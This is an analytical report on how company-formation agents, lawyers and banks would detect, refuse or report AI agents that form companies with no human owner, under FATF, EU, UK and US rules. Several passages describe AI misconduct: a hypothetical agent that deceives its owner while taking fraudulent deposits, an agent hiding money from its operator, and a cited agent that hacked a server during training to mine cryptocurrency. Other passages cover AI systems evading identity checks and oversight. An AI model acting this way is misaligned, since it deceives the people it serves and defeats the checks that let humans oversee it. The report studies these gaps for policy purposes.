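Mentat's *The human-optional corporation* summarises a *Financial Times* article in which Argentina's president, Javier Milei, called for a "non-human corporation" that AI agents or robots would run with no human shareholder, owner or director. If the law allowed such companies, they would be lawful clients, but a professional checking one under FATF's rules would look for a beneficial owner who, by design, did not exist.

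### Manfred and Aineko LLC

While Delaware was drafting, ClawBank, which builds financial services for AI agents, announced that its agent Manfred had already formed a company. According to JBizNews, ClawBank posted on X on 1 May 2026 that Manfred had registered Aineko LLC in Ohio and obtained an employer identification number, the tax number that the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) gives businesses. ClawBank also said that nobody had directly told Manfred to do this and that no AI agent had done it before.

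These are several separate claims, and different records would be needed to confirm them.

| ClawBank's claim | What could confirm it | Who holds the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aineko LLC exists | Its articles of organisation | Ohio's Secretary of State, as a public record |
| It has a tax number | The application and the IRS's reply | The IRS and the company, in confidence |
| Manfred has a bank account | The account-opening file | The bank, in confidence |
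| Manfred acted without direct instruction | The agent's prompts, tools and logs | ClawBank |

A valid Ohio filing would prove that Aineko exists, but not whether Manfred, its developers or a hired filing service had prepared the papers. The state's articles of organisation give the company's name and the name and address of a statutory agent, Ohio's term for a registered agent, who must accept the appointment. Someone has to sign the form, but it doesn't require the members' names.

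The tax number is better evidence of who stood behind the company. The IRS requires a private business to name a "responsible party", who must be a human being with ultimate control over it, and doesn't accept a nominee. If Aineko has a genuine number, the application almost certainly names a person. JBizNews doesn't identify that person or whoever signed the articles, and it mentions no identity check that a human passed. It names ClawBank's founder, Justice Conder, but only as a source on Manfred's ability to trade cryptocurrency.

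Manfred claimed to have a bank account before Aineko existed. An American bank can't open an account for software, so the account presumably belonged to a person or another company, unless Manfred used the term loosely.

The claim that nobody told Manfred to form a company is the hardest to check. Somebody built the agent, gave it money and a purpose, and connected it to tools for forming companies. An agent in that position could well decide to form one unprompted, and current agents can fill in the forms. ClawBank also had something to sell, since the same post announced that other agents could now launch companies through its service. Aineko is therefore good evidence that an AI agent can do the clerical work, but poor evidence of a company with no human owner. It most likely has a delegating owner, or something close to one.

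### Formation services that take orders from AI agents

Naive, a start-up that sells tools for businesses run by AI agents, is more open about which steps require a human. Its *Introducing /formation* describes a service that lets an agent order an LLC by sending a command. Every founder must first pass an identity check with an outside company, Footprint. The agent then submits a proposed name, a state, an industry code and a short description of the business. A human operator pays the $249 fee on a checkout page. The agent then sends a final command, and the order goes to Doola, which files the formation papers. The fee also covers a registered agent and the application for a tax number.

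Naive says on its page that an AI agent can form a company through its service only when a verified person or entity stands behind the filing, though it criticizes older services because they "all require a human founder in the loop". It also claims that this verification satisfies federal ownership reporting, but companies formed in the United States no longer have to report their owners under that rule.

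The sample order in Naive's instructions describes the client's business as "Faceless YouTube business". A European formation agent would have to ask what that meant and where the money would come from. Naive's software checks that the description is there and that the industry code is valid, and returns an error if something is missing. Naive also suggests that customers form a "fleet" of LLCs, one for each business an agent runs, and points out that an owner can later sell one by transferring the membership. The identity check covers the founders, and its page mentions no further check on a buyer.

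Meow, a financial technology company, offers company formation and a bank account together. *AI Agents Can Now Form Your Company* (Arvanaghi, 2026) announced on 28 May that an agent could form an LLC, corporation or partnership in any American state, open an account for it and issue its first card in one conversation. The customer sets limits on payments, and by default an agent can't move money by itself. Sensitive steps take place through a secure link outside the chat.

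Arvanaghi doesn't explain who passes an identity check, or when. Federal law settles part of this by requiring the bank behind the account to identify the business customer, anyone who owns at least 25% of it, and one individual with significant responsibility for running it. So Meow's customers should need an identified human to get an account, whatever is required to form the company. The announcement also advertises to founders abroad and says Meow supports customers from Cayman, Panama and several other places. A cautious bank would examine customers from some of these places more closely.

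### Who looks at the order

An AI agent's order for an American LLC can pass through six sets of hands.

| Step | Who handles it | Human identified? | Must anyone ask about owners and purpose, and report suspicions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | The platform's software | Depends on the service; Naive requires it | No |
| Filing | A formation company | No legal duty | No |
| Registration | The state registry | Usually only a signatory | No |
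| Address for legal papers | A registered agent | A contact person in Delaware; rules vary by state | No |
| Tax number | The IRS | Yes, a responsible party | No |
| Bank account | A bank | Yes, owners and one controlling person | Yes |

Nobody before the bank has a general legal duty to ask what the company is for, though a human employee may look at the order at any of these steps, and a conscientious filing company may question a strange one. Naive's process makes such questions less likely, because its order reaches Doola with the founders already verified, the fee paid and nothing obvious left to check.

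The identity check excludes some clients. An agent that invented a founder would have to get the fake identity past Footprint, which is much harder than typing a name into an email. An agent with no human behind it would therefore need to recruit a real person as a front, which would at least give investigators someone to question. But the check establishes only that the founder exists, and because the service is designed for an AI agent to do the rest, an order placed by an agent is not a warning sign.

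A bank is the most likely to examine a company more closely, but a company that holds only cryptocurrency may never approach one. Conder said in May that Manfred could already trade more than 30 cryptocurrencies.

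## Would a gatekeeper notice that an AI agent gives the instructions?

When an AI agent orders a company through one of the American services just described, there may be nobody reading the order. A small formation agent that works by email is better placed to notice the AI, because a person reads the messages and can ask for more information. What that person would notice depends on which of the three clients is writing and whether the formation agent insists on speaking to somebody.

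### What the formation agent sees

All three clients send the same first email, asking for a company, an address and a nominee director, and offering to pay with the proceeds of a cryptocurrency sale. Their behaviour differs only once the formation agent asks them for something.

| What the formation agent sees | Delegating owner | Front person | No human owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages | Prompt and fluent, from her AI agent | The same | The same |
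| Identity document | Genuine, and hers | Genuine, and his | Invented, or a stranger's |
| Phone or video call | She answers and can describe her workshop | He answers, but may know little about the business | No real client can take it |
| Source of the money | An exchange's record in her name | Perhaps a record in his name that doesn't fit his income | Cryptocurrency with no real person to account for it |
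| Later instructions | She can confirm or correct them | He confirms all of them | Nobody can confirm them |

A formation agent can easily clear the furniture designer, our delegating owner, with one call. The client with no human owner should be the easiest to catch, as long as the agent demands something only a living person can supply. Forged identities make that check less reliable. GCFFC's *Financial Crime Fighting in the Digital Age* (2026), the report of an October summit on financial crime, describes AI as already defeating the identity checks that firms make on new clients.

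The front person is the hardest of the three, because the only false statement in his file is that he is in charge.

### Warning signs written for hidden people

FATF's *Guidance for a Risk-Based Approach for Trust and Company Service Providers* (2019) lists 27 risk factors about the client alone, and FATF issued companion guides for lawyers and accountants the same year. Several of these factors would appear in all three cases simply because an AI agent does the writing.

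One red flag is a client who avoids meetings or is hard to reach without good reason. AML-CFT's *Indicators of concealed beneficial ownership* reproduces a FATF list that includes another, a client who insists on using an intermediary in every interaction. The designer deals with the formation agent through an intermediary, though for the harmless reason that she dislikes paperwork. AML-CFT's *Lawyers AML/CFT red flags* adds unexplained requests for speed and unusual familiarity with the rules on identifying clients. An AI agent is likely to know those rules well and to answer within seconds, whoever it works for.

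The unexplained nominee director is the clearest warning in the first email, but all three clients ask for one. Their offer to pay in cryptocurrency is less of a warning, because FATF is concerned about clients who *insist* on it to stay anonymous.

A missing business reason would be a warning sign, but an AI agent can easily write a sensible one. FATF asks the professional to be reasonably satisfied that the work has a commercial or personal rationale. The professional need not assess that rationale objectively if it appears reasonable and genuine. A paragraph about selling furniture online would probably pass, even if it were false.

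Two other signs fit the front person. One is a client whose funds are out of proportion to his age, income or occupation. The other is a company whose managers seem to act on the instructions of "unknown or inappropriate person(s)". The second sign describes him almost exactly, but the formation agent has to notice it, for example when he can't answer a simple question on a call and promises to reply by email.

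If the formation agent supplies the nominee director, as the email requests, it will receive the instructions itself. It would then have every message on file and could ask the owner to confirm the important ones.

*Red Flag Indicators* (2018), guidance from the English legal regulator CILEx Regulation, warns that honest clients may use the same methods as launderers, and that suspicion is more likely to be justified when several signs appear together. This is sensible advice for human clients, but when an AI agent gives the instructions, several signs can have one innocent cause. A professional who counts lack of personal contact, use of an intermediary, great speed and good knowledge of the rules as four separate warnings will then overestimate the risk.

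FATF's warning signs are also written for cases where a person is hiding behind the client. They refer to "the person giving instructions", and their example of a suspicious nominee is a friend or relative who takes instructions from the beneficial owner. A professional could read these signs broadly enough to cover an AI agent, but none of them describes a client with no person behind it.

### Newer guidance on AI

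FATF's 2025 *Horizon Scan AI and Deepfakes* lists AI agents among the technologies that create new laundering risks, and warns of agents running laundering operations with minimal human oversight. It also raises concerns about professions outside banking, because they now provide more of their services entirely online.

The paper's practical advice suits banks better than formation agents, who rarely see payments. The warning signs it passes on from financial intelligence units include rapid payments to newly opened accounts, money that leaves as soon as it arrives, and several customers using the same device. The paper includes one scenario set in a formation agency, but the offender is the professional, a specialist who uses an AI system to plan how to evade sanctions.

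The paper does not discuss who or what drafts the instructions a professional receives. In its examples, criminals are generally behind the AI agents, so the task is still to find those criminals. The paper does not cover AI agents that act for nobody.

In Europe, AMLA's summary of its September 2026 standard says it covers what information firms collect about clients and how they verify it. A front person would satisfy such checks. AMLA describes the standard as flexible enough for firms to choose the most effective measures, so a cautious firm could add a live call. AMLA's coming guidelines on suspicious behaviour would be the natural place to set out when firms should make one.

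The International Compliance Association observes in *AI threats on the horizon* that compliance professionals have long treated human interaction as evidence of legitimacy, and that AI now tests this assumption. But a formation agent who corresponds with a client by email may not have had any human interaction to rely on.

### Telling AI from people in writing

People are poor at recognising AI in writing, and were already poor at it with models that are now well out of date. In the best-known recent test, by Jones and Bergen, 284 participants each completed eight rounds. In each round, an interrogator exchanged messages with a human and an AI system side by side for five minutes, then decided which was the human (*Inverse Turing Bench*, 2026).

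*Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) reports that when GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model from early 2025, was told to adopt a persona, interrogators chose it as the human, rather than the real person, in 73% of games. Guessing would have given 50%. Frequent use of chatbots and knowledge of how they work made no consistent difference to the interrogators' accuracy.

How well a model passes as human depends heavily on its prompt. In an earlier study by the same researchers, the older GPT-4 with the best prompt passed as human in 49.7% of games, while real people passed in 66%. A larger and looser test by Jannai and colleagues had more than 1.5 million players, who chatted for two minutes with either a person or a bot. Players identified their partner correctly in 68% of games overall, but in only 60% of games with a bot.

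These interrogators knew they might be talking to a machine and were trying to catch it. A formation agent reading an order for a company has no such warning, and an AI is harder to spot in business emails than in small talk because honest clients' emails are formulaic too. But the interrogators had only a few minutes and no power to demand anything, while a formation agent can correspond for weeks and ask for a passport.

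### Telling AI from people in speech

Recorded voices have become almost as hard to judge. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) found in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* that listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker's about 80% of the time, and recognised a voice as AI-generated only about 60% of the time. Listeners in *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* tended to label even cheap clones as human. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a more encouraging experiment in English and Mandarin, in which listeners spotted about 73% of the fakes.

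*Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), which used 16 excerpts from simulated scam calls, is the closest of these studies to a formation agent's phone call. On average, participants did worse than chance. They often mistook AI voices for human ones and human voices for AI because they relied on pauses, hesitations and emotion, which speech software can increasingly imitate.

A short course probably wouldn't help staff much. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI voices but did not make their answers more accurate. The researchers hope more specialised training could build on this brain response.

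Live conversation is harder to fake than a recording. In *Human or Machine?*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) recorded 28 people talking to nine AI systems that listen and reply in speech. They then collected 2,968 judgments from 397 participants on whether the second speaker in each dialogue was human. Participants took the AI systems for human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English and 70% for those speaking Chinese.

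The AI systems' answers made sense and stayed consistent, but their regular rhythm, flat emotion and lack of ordinary stumbles revealed that they were AI. Familiarity with AI seemed to help, since the most familiar participants were right 78.8% of the time and the least familiar 64.2%.

A formation agent who insisted on a call in 2025 therefore had a reasonable chance of noticing a synthetic client. That chance is less clear now. The participants judged recordings of 20 to 60 seconds, much shorter than a proper interview, but the systems they heard date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones are likely to be more convincing.

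None of these experiments had an AI client approach a lawyer, accountant or formation agent, and the clients in the *Global Shell Games* emails were human researchers. Any estimate of what a gatekeeper would notice therefore has to combine separate studies of whether people can recognise AI and how gatekeepers treat strangers.

### Why detecting AI would settle little

Software that recognised AI writing without error would flag the designer's emails, because her AI agent wrote them. It would also flag emails from a client who writes poor English and asks a chatbot to tidy up each message. As more honest people use AI for their correspondence, formation agents can infer less about who owns a company from the fact that an AI wrote an email.

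Flags are even less reliable if clients with no human owner are rare, because most flags will then be false. Nobody knows how many such clients there are, so these figures are invented. Suppose 5 of 10,000 new clients have no human owner, and a formation agent's checks flag 3 of those 5 and 5% of the rest, which is about 500 clients. Only 3 of the roughly 503 flags, or 0.6%, would be correct.

Two variations show what would help. In the first, the formation agent replaces the ordinary checks with the perfect AI detector, and 2,000 of the honest clients use AI agents. In the second, it keeps the ordinary checks but makes a live call after each flag, which clears 95% of the flagged honest clients and none of the clients without an owner.

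| Method (all figures invented) | Clients flagged at the end | With no human owner | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary checks | 503 | 3 | 0.6% |
| Perfect AI detector | 2,005 | 5 | 0.2% |
| Ordinary checks, then a call | 28 | 3 | 11% |

The perfect detector misses nobody, but it leaves the formation agent with four times as many clients to investigate. The call does much better because it tests for a human owner, which is what the formation agent needs to know about. This advantage assumes that the call never clears a client without a human owner, and a good synthetic voice would make that false.

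At these rates, a small agency with 200 new clients a year would meet a client without an owner about once a decade. Over that decade it would flag about 100 clients, nearly all of them honest. Its staff would have good reason to conclude that flags mean nothing, and they might well accept the client without an owner even if it was flagged.

The example somewhat exaggerates the waste, because some of the 500 other flags would fall on front persons or ordinary launderers, whom the formation agent also needs to find. A flag is a small burden if it leads only to a phone call, and becomes a large one only if the professional refuses or reports every flagged client.

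### Meetings, questions and time

The argument that gatekeepers would notice an AI agent depends on what else a careful professional does, rather than on whether they can recognise synthetic speech by ear.

The simplest way for a gatekeeper to notice is to meet the client. An AI agent can't walk into an office, so it would have to recruit a front person, who might lose their nerve, tell a friend or talk to the police.

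Notaries are well placed to notice that an AI agent gives the instructions. In Germany, for example, a notary must record the founding of a private limited company, establish what the founders want and read the deed to them. Someone paid to lend their name as a founder may find this uncomfortable. The protection has been weaker since 2022, when Germany began letting founders appear by video.

Questions about purpose test the front person more than identity documents do. He may recite what the company sells, but a professional can also ask who the first customers are, why he needs a nominee, or what he would do if a supplier failed to deliver. Honest founders answer such questions badly too, so a poor answer is a reason to ask more questions. A front person who has prepared well or takes an interest in the business may still pass.

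FATF expects formation agents to learn more about a company in the normal course of their work than other advisers do. It treats a long relationship with frequent contact as a sign of lower risk, particularly where the same firm supplies the directors and keeps the books. The argument is that a firm that deals with a client every month will eventually notice if no real person is giving the instructions.

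Research on imitation gives some support to the idea that familiarity helps people detect an AI imitation. Wellyanto and colleagues cite a study in which AI imitations of one person did far better against strangers than against acquaintances. In their own experiment, they gave an AI system ten years of one author's messages and had it imitate him in text chats with his friends and colleagues, who picked the real author over the system in 13 of 20 rounds and preferred the system to a human friend's imitation in 7 of 10. With so few rounds, neither result differs reliably from chance, so the experiment doesn't establish that familiarity protects anyone against a system with that much material.

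Familiarity also helps only if the professional knew the human before the AI agent took over. An accountant who has worked with the designer for ten years may notice when her emails change. A formation agent who has only ever dealt with her AI agent knows only the AI agent's manner, so its emails would seem normal.

Later conduct may reveal more than correspondence. FATF's warning signs include activities that don't match a company's stated purpose, unexplained and repeated changes to its structure, and turnover too high for its number of employees. An AI-run entity could easily show the last sign, but so could the designer's company if software let her run a large business alone.

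An accountant might notice that a profitable company has paid nothing to any human being for years, a sign that isn't on FATF's list. This would be odd, because most owners eventually want money out of a company, as salary, dividends or a loan. It wouldn't be proof, since plenty of founders reinvest everything, but the accountant would have good reason to ask the owner what the profits are for.

These points are persuasive for notaries, for accountants with regular clients and for formation agents who supply directors. They are much weaker for cheap online formation firms, which may sell a company once and never hear from the buyer again. FATF treats a one-off job to set up a complex structure as riskier for this reason. An AI agent would probably email these online firms first, and many of them asked for no identification in the email experiments.

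### When the firm automates its own checks

A professional firm can also use software to do much of its client checking, including reading the passport, searching the sanctions lists and filling in the file. Banks use a different kind of software to monitor payments. REMI Network's *Real estate flies red flags of money laundering* quotes FATF guidance which accepts that such monitoring won't suit most lawyers because of the nature of their services.

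Software is good at comparing one client with thousands of others. FATF describes a financial institution that asked a company with suspicious transactions for photographs of its premises. The institution's software found that the backgrounds closely resembled those in a counterfeit from an earlier high-risk customer. A formation agency could similarly use software to discover that thirty supposedly unrelated clients had all ordered from one device. An employee who opened the thirty files on different days would probably never connect them.

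A checklist is less likely to reveal that something is missing if the form has no box for it. If the form asks for a name, a document, a shareholding and a purpose, a client who supplies all four has a complete file, even if no human owner exists. FATF's 2019 guidance warns that a formation agent who relies entirely on a checklist can fail in its duties when other signs of crime are clear. FATF's newer paper adds that criminals could train AI systems on published guidance to avoid the known signs. Such systems would evade a fixed list more easily than an employee who asks unexpected questions.

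The firm might also use an AI system to interview clients, in which case an AI agent could apply for a company and another AI system could approve it. Li and colleagues tested nine off-the-shelf AI models as judges of recorded conversations and found that they could not reliably tell a machine from a human. A model the researchers built for the task did much better. A firm that asked a general-purpose chatbot whether a caller was human would therefore have had little protection, at least with the models of 2025.

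The new EU Regulation will require a person to take part when AI helps decide whether to accept a client. That person may still see only a summary showing that every check has passed. They would also need to see the correspondence to notice that the client has never spoken to anyone at the firm.

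## Would a gatekeeper have to refuse or report the client?

If the formation agent notices that an AI agent is writing the emails, up to three duties could apply. The formation agent must refuse a client or owner it cannot identify, and it must report a suspicion that money comes from crime. If a lawyer received the same request, the profession's ethics rules might also require the lawyer to stop acting for the client. Each of these duties can apply without the others.

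No court or regulator appears to have applied these duties to a client run by an AI agent, so the answers have to come from the wording of the laws, which a judge might read differently.

### Why an AI agent's emails are no ground for a report

It isn't illegal to let software write to a formation agent. The duty to report depends on a suspicion of crime. Article 69 of the new EU Regulation lists what can support a suspicion, including the client's characteristics, the pattern of transactions, the origin of the money, and whether all this fits what the firm already knows. An AI agent's involvement could contribute to a suspicion, but it doesn't point to a crime by itself.

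Under section 330 of the Proceeds of Crime Act, British professionals have a duty to report when they know, suspect or have reasonable grounds to suspect that another person is laundering money. In *R v Da Silva* (2006), the Court of Appeal held that suspicion means seeing a possibility that is more than fanciful, and that a vague feeling of unease is not enough. This threshold is low, but thinking that a machine wrote a message is not enough to meet it.

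The formation agent does have to resolve any doubt about whether the instructions are the client's own, at least in the EU. English solicitors have a similar duty under their code of conduct. If they have reason to suspect that instructions don't represent the client's wishes, they cannot act until they are satisfied that the instructions do. In either place, one phone call to the furniture designer would normally settle the matter, and the formation agent could then accept her as a client.

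An American formation agent has no federal duty to make that decision, but a lawyer probably does in a state that has adopted the ABA's rule on inquiring into clients, because a lawyer can hardly assess a client without knowing who it is.

### The front person is an owner in law

The front person will hold every share but intends to do whatever the AI agent decides. His shares meet the Regulation's 25% threshold, so he is a beneficial owner no matter who makes the decisions.

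The formation agent must also look for anyone who controls the company by other means, but only a human being can qualify. Article 53 defines control as the "possibility" of exercising significant influence and imposing decisions. A front person who is the sole shareholder can usually overrule the AI agent, even if they never do, so they may meet this definition too.

A front person who took orders from an ordinary launderer would have to name the launderer as the nominator. But under the Regulation, as under FATF's standards, only people and legal entities can be nominators, so a front person who takes orders only from an AI agent has no nominator to disclose. The exclusion for nominees in the American ownership law would likewise not have applied to him.

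European law therefore counts the human who holds the shares as a beneficial owner and also requires the professional to look for whoever actually controls the company, but it has no category for a controller that isn't human.

This matters less if someone other than the front person controls the AI agent. Somebody set up the agent, gave it a goal and probably pays for the computers it runs on. If that person isn't the front person and can still change the agent's instructions, they may well be the real controller, which would make this an ordinary case of concealed ownership. A formation agent who has noticed the AI should therefore ask who set it up and who can stop it.

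Much also depends on whether the front person is honest about the arrangement. If he says he owns the company and lets an AI agent run it, the formation agent understands the control structure, as Article 20 requires, and may accept him, probably as a higher-risk client. Many people own companies they leave entirely to managers.

Suppose the client claims to run the business himself but can't say on the phone what it sells. The formation agent must be satisfied that it knows who the beneficial owner is, so it must refuse him unless further questions resolve the doubt. Britain's *Money Laundering, Terrorist Financing and Transfer of Funds* regulations (2017) lead to nearly the same result, since they also require the professional to be satisfied about the owner and to take reasonable steps to understand who controls the company.

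Whether the formation agent should report the client depends on where his money comes from. The agent has good reason for suspicion if a man on a modest wage cannot explain a large sum in cryptocurrency, or if he is being paid for the use of his name, because strangers don't normally pay people to own things.

He is also taking a considerable risk. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) examines people whom AI agents hire for small jobs, sometimes through RentAHuman, a website made for this purpose. In one scenario, the hired people set up a company for an illegal pyramid scheme that the AI agent's user never wanted. Krook argues that their guilt depends on what they knew. Someone who knew nothing is an "innocent agent", a person whom another uses to commit a crime, but someone who suspected and chose not to ask may be guilty through wilful ignorance.

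*Operational Agency* (2026) suggests a harsher outcome, in which the nearest human is blamed however little control they had. Its example is a fatal 2018 incident involving an Uber test car, after which prosecutors charged the safety driver but found no basis for charging the company. A person fronting for an AI-run entity would be just as easy to find.

### Whether a manager's name can fill the gap

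If the professional finds no owner, they record the senior managing official instead. An AI-run company could try to pass the check by relying on that official's name.

This fallback applies only to clients that are already companies or similar bodies, so it cannot help the sender of the email, who wants to form a new company. Until that company exists, the client is whoever placed the order. An AI agent without a human owner would therefore fail the first check, which is of the client's identity.

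The fallback matters when an existing company hires, say, an accountant. Suppose the company's last human member has left, as in Bayern's method, and the company has hired a nominee director. Under the British regulations, a professional who has exhausted all possible means of finding the owner "may treat" the senior person responsible for managing the company as its beneficial owner. *ECSH63470*, HMRC's guidance page on this regulation, has the reader check whether the firm exhausted those means and whether it treated the senior person as the owner. An accountant could record the nominee director's name, keep notes of the search, and answer yes to both questions.

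The position is harder for an accountant who has noticed the AI agent. The British fallback applies to the person responsible for managing the company. The accountant has reason to think the director does not manage it, so recording his name anyway would be hard to defend to an inspector.

The EU's wording is looser because it counts any human who is an executive member of the management body as a senior managing official, so a nominee director could qualify without managing anything. But its documentation requirements are stricter. The file must also record that no beneficial owner was found, and the company must explain why.

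That explanation is probably the accountant's best chance of catching an ownerless company. A company can have no beneficial owner for an ordinary reason, such as having 300 small shareholders, and can prove it by listing their names. A company without members has no such list. If two companies own each other, the list leads from one to the other and back without reaching a person.

Even then, neither the Regulation nor the British rules require a professional to refuse a company merely because it has no beneficial owner. An accountant who understands the company's structure and purpose and can account for its money may apparently take it on. So an AI-run company could pass the checks with a human name in its file, and in the EU it could do so without anyone lying.

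### No human owner and a new company

Article 21 in the EU and regulation 31 in Britain require the formation agent to refuse this client and to consider making a report. A narrow exception covers lawyers who are only working out a client's legal position. A lawyer could perhaps answer a general question about company law from an unidentified sender, but could not then form the company.

Whether the gatekeeper must report the client after refusing it depends on what the AI agent did. If the agent sent a forged passport and cannot say where its cryptocurrency came from, crime is a real possibility. The EU expressly requires gatekeepers to report any suspicion that arises from failed checks, and a British formation agent would very likely suspect that some person was laundering money.

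Suppose an AI agent openly writes that it has no owner and earned its money by selling software, and attaches the invoices. The formation agent must still refuse, because no document can identify a client who isn't a person. But if the invoices are convincing, the formation agent may have nothing to report. The only record would then be a note of the refusal in its own files, where a supervisor might read it years later. This seems like a flaw from the standpoint of AI safety, because an AI agent that holds money and has no human in charge is worth knowing about even if it earned the money honestly.

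The formation agent may also doubt that the AI agent's account is legally possible. Software cannot own property, so the cryptocurrency presumably belongs to someone, perhaps the person who first ran the AI agent. If that person doesn't know the money exists, the AI agent may be keeping it from them. A formation agent could reasonably find that suspicious, or could equally decide that the question was for someone else to resolve.

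In the United States, the formation agent has neither duty, but a lawyer faces a different obstacle because a lawyer must have a client. The ABA's model rules let an organisation be a client if it acts through its authorised "constituents", such as its officers and shareholders. An AI agent with no company and no human behind it is neither a person nor an organisation, so the lawyer apparently has nobody to represent.

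### When no human committed the crime

A suspicion report presupposes a predicate offence, the crime that produced the money. If an AI agent obtained the money, there may be a victim who suffered a loss but no person who committed a crime.

Suppose the furniture designer tells her AI agent to raise €20,000 for her workshop. The agent takes deposits from forty customers for tables it knows she cannot make, and tells her that these are ordinary advance orders. She didn't intend to cheat anyone and didn't know it was happening. The case would be simple if she had told the agent to cheat people. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains that an owner who intends the crime is guilty in the same way as anyone who uses a tool to commit one.

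In *Hard AI Crime*, Nerantzi and Sartor (2024) apply the title phrase to cases in which nobody, human or artificial, can legitimately be punished. Their example is a trading agent that manipulates a market despite its designer's best efforts to prevent it. Krook reaches the same conclusion about a misaligned agent, because its user and developer both lack the guilty mind that most crimes require and the agent itself isn't a legal person. As an actual example of such conduct, Krook cites an agent at the Chinese company Alibaba that hacked a server during training to mine cryptocurrency, though its task didn't call for this.

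The literature on AI crime is mostly about whom to punish, and little of it seems to address whether customers' deposits can be the proceeds of crime if nobody committed one. An old English case, *Walters v Lunt* (1951), suggests an answer. The court held that two parents could not be guilty of receiving a stolen tricycle from their seven-year-old son, because a child that young could not commit theft and the tricycle was therefore not stolen. A project at the Max Planck Institute in Germany compares AI agents with children, as actors who may behave criminally but cannot be culpable. On that comparison, the deposits would not be criminal property either.

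The modern statute, Britain's *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, is worded differently. Section 340 defines criminal conduct as conduct that is an offence in the United Kingdom, or would be if it happened there, and makes it "immaterial" who carried it out. A prosecutor could argue that this covers an AI agent. More likely, it means that a launderer can be convicted even if the police never found the thief. There must still be an offence, and fraud requires dishonesty. The Crown Prosecution Service, which prosecutes in England and Wales, tells its lawyers that they must prove the property is criminal, so the whole case could fail without an underlying offence.

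The same section also requires the property to be "a person's benefit" from the conduct. The designer meets this requirement because the designer got the money. But if an AI agent with no human owner held the deposits, no person would have benefited until the AI obtained a company, which is a person in law. The formation agent would then have supplied the person the section requires, but there would still be no crime.

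EU and American law seem to have the same gap. The EU's definition of laundering lets a court infer the launderer's knowledge and intent from the circumstances, and the directive behind it allows a conviction without identifying the original criminal. But someone must still have been criminally involved in an offence. In the United States, the obvious predicate offence would be wire fraud, which requires an intent to defraud.

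The gap can close later, once the customers complain and the designer learns the truth. Under England's Theft Act 1968, a person who comes by property innocently can still steal it by dishonestly keeping it. If the designer dishonestly keeps the money, it could become criminal property because of what she did, whatever one thinks about her AI agent.

None of this changes the duty to report much, because the missing offender is mainly a problem for prosecutors. A formation agent doesn't have to decide whether a crime occurred. It sees complaints about missing tables and a sum in cryptocurrency, and would naturally suspect that the designer cheated her customers. That suspicion is enough for a report, and the law protects the formation agent if it turns out that no crime occurred. To rely on the gap, the formation agent would have to be confident that no human meant any harm, and it could almost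 never know that from a few emails.

Scholars disagree about how to solve this problem. *'Hard AI Crime'* describes an unpleasant choice between punishing people who aren't to blame and relying on private lawsuits and administrative penalties, which may not deter such harms. Nerantzi and Sartor would instead deter the AI agents, by designing them to count legal sanctions against an action. This might work for a trading agent whose developer cooperates, but it is hard to see how it would restrain a misaligned agent that had escaped its developer's control.

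Krook prefers strict liability, meaning guilt without proof of intent, for users and hired humans where a risk is common knowledge. The designer would then have committed a predicate offence, but she would be convicted for trusting a tool that deceived her. *AI Systems and Criminal Liability* calls it premature to hold AI systems directly accountable, partly because it says AI can perform only one or a few specific tasks. That is no longer true, although AI agents still have no legal personality.

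For laundering alone, a smaller change might be enough. British law already treats foreign conduct as criminal if it would be an offence if it were done in the United Kingdom. Parliament could add conduct that would be an offence if a human had done it knowingly. The money from it would then count as criminal without anyone having to decide whether to blame the designer.

### The outcomes compared

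The EU column is based on the rules that apply from July 2027. The American column covers formation agents, and lawyers in states that have adopted the ABA's rule.

| Client | European Union | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delegating owner | Accept once she confirms the instructions; no report unless the money is suspicious | The same | Formation agent has no duty to check or report; lawyer must inquire |
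| Front person | May accept if he is open about the AI agent and can explain the money; otherwise refuse, and report if the money seems criminal | Much the same | Formation agent may accept; lawyer must inquire, and refuse to help with a crime |
| No human owner, wants a new company | Refuse; report if the failed checks or the money arouse suspicion | Refuse; report if a person seems to be laundering money | Formation agent has no duty to refuse or report; lawyer has no client to represent |
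| No human owner, existing company | May accept after recording that it has no beneficial owner | May accept, if a senior person really manages it | Formation agent has no duty to ask; lawyer must inquire |

American money-laundering and sanctions laws still apply to the formation agent, who is always free to go to the police. A British professional who suspects laundering and carries on may commit a crime under section 328 of the Proceeds of Crime Act, which covers anyone who joins an arrangement they suspect helps another person keep or use criminal property.

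### What a report would achieve

A report about an AI-run client would first wait in a queue. An analyst would then compare the names in it with earlier reports and police records, but an invented name would probably match nothing. The cryptocurrency wallet address is likely to be more useful, because payments into the wallet may be traceable to an exchange that has identified its customers, and one of those customers may be the person who set up the AI agent.

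Financial intelligence units can also stop money from moving. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/1640* (2024) covers suspending transactions, instructing firms to monitor a client, and sending them alerts. In Britain, a professional who asks the National Crime Agency for consent must normally wait up to seven working days for an answer. A refusal blocks the deal for another 31 days, and a court can extend that period.

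When a formation agent refuses a client, though, there may be little to freeze. The company doesn't exist, so it has no bank account, and the formation agent holds at most a fee. Authorities can order a regulated exchange to block an account, and the issuers of some digital currencies can disable coins at specific addresses. Nobody can freeze bitcoin in a wallet whose keys only the AI agent has.

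The missing offender may cause more trouble here than it did for the duty to report. Britain can confiscate property without convicting anyone, and American prosecutors can bring a case against the property itself, but both must still connect the property to a crime. The forty customers are in a better position because they can sue for their deposits without proving a crime. English courts have frozen cryptocurrency for victims who could describe the people holding it only as "persons unknown", but an AI agent with no human owner isn't a person. If the agent had obtained a company, the customers could at least have sued the company.

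There appears to be no standard category for reporting a suspicion that an AI agent controls a client. AMLA's *Consultation on the draft ITS on the format for reporting suspicions* (2026) describes reporting templates for different kinds of business. All the EU's financial intelligence units would have to adopt these templates, but the description doesn't mention AI. A professional could still explain the suspicion in ordinary words, but an analyst looking for every such report would have to guess which words people had used.

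Reports could easily include a label for clients who seem to have no human in charge. In November 2024 FinCEN asked American financial institutions to put a set phrase in any report involving deepfakes, so that its analysts could search for it. That phrase was for criminals who use AI to deceive a bank, so these clients would need a separate one.

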